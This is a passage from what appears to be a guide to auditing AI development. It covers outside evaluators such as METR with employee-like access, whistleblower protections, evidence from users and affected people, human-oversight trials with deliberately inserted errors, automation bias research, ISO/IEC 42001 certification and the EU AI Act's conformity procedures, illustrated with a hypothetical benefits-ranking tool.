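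Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting leaks by giving each auditor only the access their task requires. Auditors could examine the most sensitive files in a "clean room", a computer environment from which they can't copy anything. Access can also expire after a set time. OpenAI used this approach when it let the evaluator Apollo Research inspect a limited amount of the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. Gomez and colleagues also recommend that auditors review internal messages under supervision. Auditors should make sure that interviews aren't supervised too, since few people will criticise their manager while someone from the company is listening.

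The choice of auditor involves a similar trade-off. Employees know the company and can work inside its security, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging itself. An outside firm looks more independent but may not know whether staff follow the written procedures, and the company has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This seems sensible, provided that the board, not the chief executive, decides whether to dismiss the head of audit.

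Few companies have promised anything like this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. On internal audit, seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, for stating that its policy is subject to independent internal audit, but it did not make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only paperwork. Anthropic scored 25 per cent. Companies scored somewhat better on outside audits. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent for promising one every year. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, but limited its outside reviews to whether it had followed its procedures.

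No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These scores measure written promises. A company may have good internal auditors whom its policy doesn't mention, or it may not keep a promise it made.

### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

Outsiders gained more access during 2026, at least at two companies. Much of the change involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Early in the year, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence METR reviewed included a less redacted version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. This material is useful, but Anthropic's staff wrote all of it.

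In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. The company compared the arrangement to placing bank examiners inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

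The main advantage of working in the company's offices is that an auditor can get answers that staff haven't prepared. The auditor can overhear a disagreement, ask a follow-up question the same afternoon, and talk to a junior engineer whom the company wouldn't have put forward for a formal interview.

Readers outside the company may see little of what such an evaluator learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the post. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had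 made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers know how much is missing. But they still can't check the reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement in choosing between them. A company could reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by letting a second evaluator, with the same access, examine the first one's working papers.

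SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the plan a month before it began. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

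The objection about authority is the most serious, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its government examiners home. Anthropic bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate, which addresses one financial conflict but not friendship. METR would therefore struggle to meet METI's requirement that an auditor also look impartial. These problems don't make METR's findings false, but they do mean that a critical finding should carry more weight than a reassuring one.

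OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A report on a model's development is much less useful to the public if it appears after the company has released the next model. And if a remark in an interview points to a part of the company outside the agreed scope, the assessor may not be free to follow it up.

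### Whether staff feel free to speak

Even an auditor with full access to a company depends on what people are willing to say. Some companies have written policies that protect staff who raise concerns. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 at 90 per cent for such protections. Anthropic's policy included anonymous reporting of breaches, protection from retaliation, and a promise not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

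A dispute at OpenAI shows why the rules for speaking to outsiders also need to be clear. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

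The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may legitimately punish someone for leaking secrets, or it may use secrecy rules to get rid of a critic. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an auditor have good reason to say less, and the auditor can't tell whether they are being careful or have nothing to report.

The auditor should therefore agree on the terms in writing before the first interview. The terms should state which information staff may share, that no manager or company lawyer will attend, and that the company won't receive notes with names on them. Removing names may not be enough in a small team, where colleagues can recognise a person from one remark. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by also removing participant codes from sensitive quotations and giving few details about each organisation.

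It also helps to interview former employees, because they have less to fear. Some may hold a grudge, so the auditor needs to check what they say as carefully as a manager's reassurances. If the company refuses all private interviews, the auditor should report this as a lack of access, rather than rely on answers that staff gave in front of their managers.

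## What evidence from users and affected people can prove

Developers can explain why they built a feature, but they can't say whether it works for the people who use it or are affected by it. An auditor needs evidence from claimants and caseworkers to find out whether the benefits tool serves claimants and leaves caseworkers in control. Conventional software auditing offers little guidance here, because few of the specifications it checks against require anyone to consult the people a program affects or to test whether its users can catch its mistakes.

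### What an auditor asks about each kind of evidence

For every kind of user evidence, an auditor can ask whom the team recruited, at what stage of the project, what these people could change, and what did change. The table shows good answers for the benefits tool.

| Evidence | Who | When | What they could change | What did change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User research, such as interviews and visits to the workplace | Caseworkers from busy and quiet teams, not only those a manager suggested | Before the supplier wrote the requirements | Which problem the tool should solve | A requirement that refers to the finding |
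| Consultation with affected people | Claimants, including people whose disabilities are rare in the data | Before the office decided to buy | Whether a machine should rank claims at all | A written answer to each objection, and changes to the plan |
| Usability tests | Caseworkers who had no part in the design | On prototypes, then on the final version | Screens, wording and the order of steps | A record of each fault, its repair and a new test |
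| Trials of human oversight | A random draw of the caseworkers who will do the work | On the final version, and again after major retraining | Whether the office may start using the tool | A redesign or a delay after a failed trial |
| Complaints from a pilot | Everyone whose claim the tool ranked, provided they know about the tool | From the first day, with time to respond before full release | Whether the pilot continues | Corrected claims, and a repair of the cause |

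The "who" column is often hard to fill in. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI. The researchers running the projects usually recruited participants themselves, mostly chose future users or data labelers, and omitted many recruitment details from their papers. Some deliberately excluded people with a less direct connection to the system, such as the patients of healthcare workers who would use a tool. The auditor should therefore ask for the list of people the team invited, because an attendance list doesn't show whether absent people were invited.

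A complaint can be good evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of complaints proves very little, because a claimant at the back of the queue notices only a long wait and may not know that a tool exists. Suppose the pilot ranks 2,000 claims and the office gets three complaints. The auditor could randomly select 100 of the 400 claims in the bottom fifth and ask experienced assessors to read them. If six are urgent, there are probably about 24 urgent claims among the 400, eight times the number of complaints.

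The auditor should also check what the developers did about the three complaints they received. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes turning a reported harm into a test that the developers repeat on every later version. If the tool once sent a claimant to the back of the queue because it couldn't read a handwritten report, the developers would test each new version on a handwritten report.

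### Interviews after the design is final

Suppose the supplier's files contain detailed, clearly genuine notes of 12 interviews with caseworkers. Several caseworkers disliked the full ranking and asked for a tool that would only flag urgent claims. However, the supplier froze the design on 1 May, held the interviews in June and released the tool in July. Between the freeze and the release, it changed only two button labels and the colour of a warning.

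The notes prove that the supplier knew what caseworkers thought and that caseworkers influenced two labels and a colour, but not that users shaped the tool. If the supplier recorded no answer to the objection about ranking, the notes are evidence against the supplier, much like an impact assessment that somebody read and ignored.

Late evidence from users isn't always bad, though. Makers of medical devices are expected to run their last user test on the final design, because results from a prototype may not hold for the product. But a bad result must still be able to stop the release. The auditor can check whether the supplier had written down which findings would delay the launch, and whether the schedule left time for a redesign. If the June interviews ended three days before the launch, the supplier wasn't expecting to change much in response to them.

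One set of notes can therefore meet one criterion and fail another. The June interviews might satisfy "Caseworkers understand the labels on every screen", but not "Caseworkers and claimants commented on the tool's purpose before the office approved the requirements". They would also fall short of ISO 9241-210, which calls for user involvement throughout design and development.

AI developers often seem to involve outsiders late. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Outsiders mostly took part through prototype tests (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), which usually come after the main features have been decided. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or the people it would affect.

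In the same survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved that group. Kallina and colleagues recruited most respondents through a paid survey platform, so the percentages are rough. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from users, so an auditor should read the raw notes from user interviews as well as the summary that went to management.

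### How often participants can change a decision

Even projects that call themselves participatory rarely let people decide much. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed 80 research articles on AI systems designed with outside participants. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on the model itself, for example on its features or thresholds. In 74 projects, the project leaders chose most of the participants. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 met them only once.

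No project allowed participants to reject AI altogether, but a search for articles about AI design would miss any project in which participants had persuaded the team not to use AI.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 projects, found participation in defining the problem in 85 of them, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine. The collection shows that people can take part early, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because it excludes projects that merely tested a product with users and gave them no influence over decisions.

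Critics conclude that much participation is for show. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* argues that companies profit from wider use of AI behind a "facade of people's participation" (2024). According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after others have settled the objectives and the data.

Some practitioners defend limited participation. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, but that this was "better than nothing", and added that participants have lives of their own and can't sit in on every decision. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project should give participants control. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes projects in which early conversations with communities revealed cultural or ethical problems before they became entrenched.

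An auditor's job is to check whether claims about participation match the influence people had, not to decide how much power claimants deserve. A two-hour session with claimants can expose a problem that no developer had thought of, but it can't support a brochure that says "designed together with disabled people". Evidence can support a claim such as "We showed 20 claimants the form and changed four questions".

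Mushkani's minimum record would be enough to support such a claim. It states the stage of the project, the groups that took part, the decision they influenced, and how their input reached that decision. Teams rarely document how input reached a decision well. When Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban planning projects, three only partly explained how contributions had led to changes, and the fourth didn't explain it at all. The teams on these projects took participation seriously, so a gap in the record doesn't prove that they ignored the input.

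### A person in the loop is not evidence of oversight

Companies often describe human oversight by saying that a person makes or approves every decision. Experiments show how little this guarantees.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each person would do. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants, 12 times over. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

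Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned these 477 that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
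| Biased AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals followed the biased advice as readily as the fair advice, despite the warning. But even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. The AI's bias still affected their decisions even though they often overruled it, so an auditor can't conclude from a log full of overruled advice that oversight is working.

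The hiring task was artificial, since real jobs involve more than five minutes of sums. Most participants would also have earned more by following the AI, whether or not it was biased, so following it wasn't a mistake from their point of view. But real employers reward results too. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI.

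Researchers at the University of Washington got a similar result in a simpler hiring experiment. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HRD.

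Effort and confidence are also poor evidence that users checked an AI system's work well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, and would have honestly told an auditor that they had checked the work, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

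Working conditions affect how much people rely on an AI and how often they correct its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical professionals reading tissue images, people relied more on the AI under time pressure, and less if they had more experience. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its advice. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, unless they make the answer easy to check. An "explanation" button that a supplier offers as proof of human oversight may therefore weaken that oversight.

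A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and five of the nine studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the answer. Experienced caseworkers may well do better than people in a laboratory, but an auditor can't assume this or rely on a failure rate from another experiment, so the office has to test its own staff on its own claims.

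### How makers of medical devices test their users

Medical device and aviation regulators have long asked for this kind of test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it *human factors validation*. The manufacturer watches intended users work with the finished device to see whether they make errors that could seriously harm someone. The details below come from FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which gives nonbinding recommendations. The agency revised the text in August 2026 but left its main expectations unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

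The manufacturer recruits at least 15 representative users from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients who treat themselves at home. Its own employees don't normally qualify. Participants get the same training as real users, and some time has to pass between the training and the test because people forget.

A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The test covers every critical task, including rare ones, under realistic conditions such as poor light or several alarms at once. The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand. Participants are not allowed to think aloud during the test, because people don't do that at work.

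**Analysis of errors.** Observers record each error and each "close call" in which the user noticed the danger in time. They interview participants afterwards but can't use the interviews in place of observation, because people may make errors without noticing them. The manufacturer then looks for the cause of each error in the design, fixes it and tests the fix. Promising more training isn't enough unless further tests show that it works. The FDA prefers a change to the device over a warning, because a warning depends on somebody remembering it.

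For the benefits tool, the critical tasks would include correcting a wrong rank, noticing that the tool has missed a medical report, and switching the tool off. An auditor could ask for the list of tasks, the definition of success, the observers' notes and a record of the repairs. Most AI developers could currently produce far less than this.

Fifteen participants are enough to find common design faults but too few to measure how often people fail. A fault that affects one user in five will appear at least once among 15 participants about 96 per cent of the time, but one that affects one user in 20 will appear only about 54 per cent of the time. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18 per cent. The test also leaves out people who don't use the device themselves, in this case the claimants.

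The biggest gap concerns changes to the AI itself. At a public briefing in July 2026, FDA staff discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. According to FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer that changes the detection algorithm but not the screen only has to submit a short statement that the change doesn't affect how people use the device. This is reasonable for testing whether doctors can operate the software, but a new algorithm may miss different lesions, and a doctor who had learned to catch the old mistakes may overlook the new ones. An auditor of human oversight should want a new trial whenever retraining changes the kind of errors the tool makes.

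### A trial with deliberately inserted errors

The benefits office's criteria already require caseworkers to catch 80 per cent of the wrong rankings inserted to test them. That score can't show why they miss the rest, so a good trial also needs comparisons.

Suppose the auditor draws 30 caseworkers at random from the staff list. Over three days, at their normal pace, each reviews 120 altered copies of old claims. Twelve of these are claims that experienced assessors have independently judged urgent. Each caseworker sees four of the 12 with a correct rank, four with a wrong rank near the bottom, and four with no rank because the tool is "unavailable". The auditor rotates the claims, so that every urgent claim appears in all three ways to different people. The results might look like this:

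| What caseworkers saw | Urgent claims they placed near the front |
| --- | --- |
| A correct rank | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| No rank | 102 of 120 (85%) |
| A wrong rank | 66 of 120 (55%) |

These invented figures would fail the criterion because a wrong rank leads caseworkers to miss urgent claims they would otherwise recognise. They recognise most urgent claims without a rank, so they have the necessary skill. If they had also scored 55 per cent without a rank, the problem would lie in their training or in the claim files, and a new screen wouldn't help.

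With these success rates, the office would also place fewer urgent claims correctly if caseworkers reviewed the tool's placements than if it used the tool alone. Suppose 4,000 of the year's 20,000 claims are urgent, and the tool by itself puts 3,900 near the front and 100 at the back. Caseworkers would move 55 of the 100 near the front but wrongly move 195 of the 3,900 away from it. The office would place 3,760 urgent claims correctly with the tool and caseworkers together, 3,400 with caseworkers alone, and 3,900 with the tool alone.

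*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises similar findings in medicine, from randomised trials in which doctors working with an AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. These findings are a reason to redesign the review, perhaps by asking for a written reason before anyone moves a claim down, but not to remove the caseworkers. If the form reader broke down, the tool could misplace hundreds of claims, and only a person would notice. The auditor should report both numbers, because an office that counts only the rescued claims will think its oversight is working.

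The trial should also test for errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. If the tool normally marks claims that other papers contradict, the testers can remove some of the marks and see who still spots the contradiction.

Bias needs a different approach, because each ranking may look reasonable on its own. The testers could move all claims that involve mental illness down by a moderate amount in one batch, leave them alone in another, and compare where those claims end up. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about the correct outcome in discrimination cases, which makes it hard to establish that an AI misled anyone. The comparison avoids this legal difficulty because it doesn't require a correct outcome. If the same claim ends up at the front or the back depending on the rank the tool gave it, people are deferring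 to the tool's ranking.

After the trial, the auditor interviews the caseworkers about their misses, as a device manufacturer would. Perhaps most of them never opened the medical report because it was three clicks away, while the rank was at the top of the screen in large type. The office could then put the report on the first page and repeat the trial. Reminding staff to be careful would be cheaper but probably less effective.

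The results probably overstate how well the office normally performs, because caseworkers know about the test and it contains more errors than a normal week. To measure everyday performance more accurately, the auditor can slip a few altered claims into ordinary work over the following months and run one session at the pace of the busiest day of the year.

The method needs adapting for AI agents, which carry out many steps before anyone sees a result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and have to supervise it while it works. If an agent at the benefits office requested missing documents and closed claims when nobody replied, the testers would have to plant the fault halfway through, for example by making the agent write to an old address. They would then measure whether the supervisor stopped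 the agent before it closed the claim.

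## What certificates and official approvals attest

A certificate or official approval is someone else's conclusion, usually presented without the supporting evidence. An auditor can rely on it only for what that person examined. For example, an auditor might ask how a benefits office knows that its caseworkers catch a ranking tool's mistakes, and the supplier might hand over a certificate for its "AI management system". Even if the certificate is genuine and the certifier was strict, it isn't evidence that caseworkers catch mistakes if the certifier read the supplier's policies but never watched a caseworker.

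### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for how organisations of any size manage the AI they develop, provide or use. According to *What is an AIMS?*, a Japanese introduction from isms.jp, the standard differs from older management standards mainly in requiring impact assessments, attention to the AI life cycle, and clear rules for handling data.

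A certification auditor at the benefits tool's supplier would start with the procedure for impact assessments. The standard requires the organisation to consider how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, so the auditor reads some completed assessments to check whether staff followed the procedure. The auditor also looks for life-cycle rules on specifying, testing, releasing and monitoring a system, and for records that people applied them. ISO/IEC 5338 describes these steps in more detail. The data rules should cover where data comes from, how good it is and how the team prepares it. The auditor also checks whether the supplier has settled how it divides responsibilities with the company that sold it a language model and with the benefits office.

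The standard also contains a reference list of 38 controls. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses its own measures, and then checks them against the list for omissions. It can leave out a control if it justifies leaving it out in a document called the *statement of applicability*. Anyone relying on the certificate should ask for that document, because two certified companies may have adopted quite different controls.

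The organisation also decides which risks it will accept. The supplier could record that a wrongly ranked claimant might wait three extra months, classify this as tolerable, have a manager sign the assessment, and still conform to the standard. The certifier checks whether the supplier considered the claimants, but lets the supplier decide whether it treated them acceptably.

Bodies that certify management systems already followed a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas that need specialised knowledge. The new standard's contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) shows about three pages on specific technical competence, followed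 by rules on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest and the use of outside technical experts.

Two of the standard's annexes, which fill 14 of its 31 pages, cover how long an audit should last. The length of an audit is worth asking about because a certifier that spent two days at a company with 400 employees and 12 AI products can't have examined many files.

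The company chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a separate body checks the certifier. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria (IEC, 2025). A certificate from a certifier without accreditation for this standard is much weaker evidence, because no independent body has checked whether its auditors were competent.

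A certificate for a management system doesn't show that the supplier followed the system for every product, because the certifier examines only a sample of the work. If a supplier has 12 products and skipped the impact assessment for one of them, a benefits tool, a certifier who opens the files of three products chosen at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding the gap. Otherwise, the supplier gets its certificate without anyone noticing that the assessment doesn't exist.

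A certificate can also outlast the version of a tool that was in use when it was issued. Management system certificates normally last three years, with shorter surveillance visits in between, and a supplier that retrains its tool every month will produce 36 new versions in that time. For these reasons, the general rules for certifiers forbid companies from putting the certification mark on a product or otherwise suggesting that the certifier approved the product. Product certification is a separate activity under ISO/IEC 17065, although EVS notes that a product scheme can incorporate an audit under ISO/IEC 42006.

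The certificate is still fair evidence that the supplier has a procedure for impact assessments and that someone from outside has seen it work at least a few times. An auditor of the benefits tool could therefore spend less time on the general procedure and more on the tool's own file.

### What the EU AI Act requires developers to show

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to individual systems. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The ranking tool of an office in the EU would therefore probably count as high-risk, though the supplier might argue that ordering a queue isn't the same as judging eligibility. The Act calls the supplier the *provider* and the office the *deployer*.

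**Quality management.** The European Commission's *Article 17*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists 13 things that a provider's quality management system must cover. They include design control, data management, record-keeping, incident reports, and tests at a stated frequency before, during and after development. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each item. These requirements overlap a good deal with ISO/IEC 42001, but their purpose is narrower because the system has to ensure compliance with the Act rather than with goals the company set for itself.

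The list includes little about the people the system is for. The closest item is a procedure for communicating with authorities, customers and "other interested parties", so a supplier could satisfy all 13 items without having met a claimant.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system.

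These requirements resemble the criteria for the benefits office, but they contain no thresholds. The Act requires the provider to enable caseworkers to correct a wrong ranking. It doesn't specify how many wrong rankings they have to catch, or require anyone to test this by inserting errors. The requirement about awareness of automation bias is particularly weak, since a training slide can make people aware of it. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, a warning didn't stop professionals from following biased advice.

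*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses "automation bias" to mean trusting an AI too much. The clause doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which a caseworker distrusts the tool and overrules good rankings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that responsibility is split unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider decides where the medical report appears on the screen, while the deploying office decides how many claims a caseworker must handle in a day and who gets a poor appraisal. An auditor who examines only the provider's compliance will miss the office's decisions, which also affect whether oversight works.

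**Documentation.** The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the technical file, and it is closer to what an auditor of development would ask for. The provider must describe:

- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom it will use the system
- what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements
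- where the training data came from, and how the team selected, labelled and cleaned it
- which human oversight measures the system needs
- the tests, with logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- changes to the system over its life.

An auditor could therefore learn from the file that the supplier optimised the tool for speed of processing and assumed that urgent claims come with typed medical reports. The file doesn't have to cover the designs the team rejected or the option of not using AI. The Act also doesn't require developers to record their reasons when they make a decision. The file only has to be ready before the system goes on the market, so a team could write the whole rationale in the last week. Auditors therefore still need the checks on dates and earlier versions described above.

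Small companies may have less documentation to show an auditor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, complete a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. It also makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size but still requires the same level of protection. This is reasonable, since 13 written procedures would be too much for a firm of six people. But a small firm's benefits tool can do as much harm as a large firm's, and with less documentation to check, the auditor will have to rely more on interviews and machine records.

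As a public body, the office must itself assess how the tool will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire for this assessment, including an automated version, and deployers may refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. This saves work but makes it easier to complete the assessment without thinking about the claimants.

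### Who checks a provider's compliance

For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to examine an AI system before its release. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns points 2 to 8 of that annex, which include public benefits, to a procedure called *internal control*, with no outside body involved.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out the procedure's three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, and examines its technical file to see whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It then verifies that the actual design and development process matches the file. This third check is a small process audit, and a demanding one if done properly. For the benefits tool, it would mean comparing the code history and experiment log with the account in the file.

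But the provider does all this itself, and the annex doesn't bar people who took part in the work from checking it. Such an audit would fail NASA's rule on independence. The CE mark on the benefits tool would therefore attest to the supplier's own opinion, for which the supplier is legally answerable. The prospect of a fine gives this opinion some weight, and authorities can demand the file later. An auditor can also use the third check by asking who carried it out, what they compared, and which discrepancies they found. If they found none, the auditor should ask to see the working notes.

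An outside assessor, called a *notified body*, takes part in some other cases. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains that providers of biometric systems need one when the relevant harmonised standards aren't available. Products such as medical devices follow their own sector's procedure, which may also involve a notified body.

A notified body sees far more than a certifier does under ISO/IEC 42001. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and each system's technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can enter the premises where the developers work, and it periodically audits whether they still follow their procedures.

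A notified body can get access to the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and made a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, but it could make it difficult for assessors to repeat the provider's tests independently, because they need to load the model to do so. The annex also doesn't mention interviews with users or affected people. A notified body could ask for a trial of human oversight as further evidence, but it isn't required to.

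The resulting certificate identifies the system, gives the assessment's conclusions and lists any conditions. The provider must report every change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. An auditor can therefore compare the version on the certificate with the one in use, which isn't possible with a management system certificate.

### The AI Act's dates and standards at the end of 2026

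The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them a few days before because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 14 October 2026 | The first supporting standard, on quality management, takes legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as public benefits |
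| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

A supplier that advertises an "AI Act compliant" benefits tool in December 2026 is describing its preparations for rules that don't bind it yet. The claim may be honest, but no authority will have enforced those rules against anyone by then.

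A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest. If the benefits office starts using its tool in 2027, claimants could wait three years for protections that a tool introduced in 2028 must provide from the first day. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change, so an auditor should ask the supplier whether it thinks so and why.

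The quality management standard drafted as prEN 18286 is now EN 18286:2026. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. It became applicable on 14 October after the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

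A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, found that the draft of EN 18286 translated Article 17 into controls that organisations can carry out and audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no such presumption, though the work a company did for it will help with much of EN 18286.

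Following EN 18286 gives a supplier a presumption of conformity with only part of the EU AI Act. Lumenova AI (2025), a vendor of AI governance software, states on a page it has since updated that the presumption covers the list in Article 17 and the first sentence of Article 11, which requires a technical file before release. It doesn't cover Article 14, on human oversight, so a supplier that fully follows the standard must still show by other means that people can oversee its tool.

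Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for comment in May. VDE describes another, prEN 18285, which would set out the phases of a conformity assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act. It may be the most useful of the series for auditors, because the Act has little on what counts as enough evidence.

### Aviation's "learning assurance"

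Aviation had strict rules for software long before machine learning. Under the standard known as ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States, developers assign each piece of software a level based on how serious its failure would be, and higher levels require more evidence. Developers trace every requirement to code and tests, and measure whether the tests exercised all the code. At the highest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

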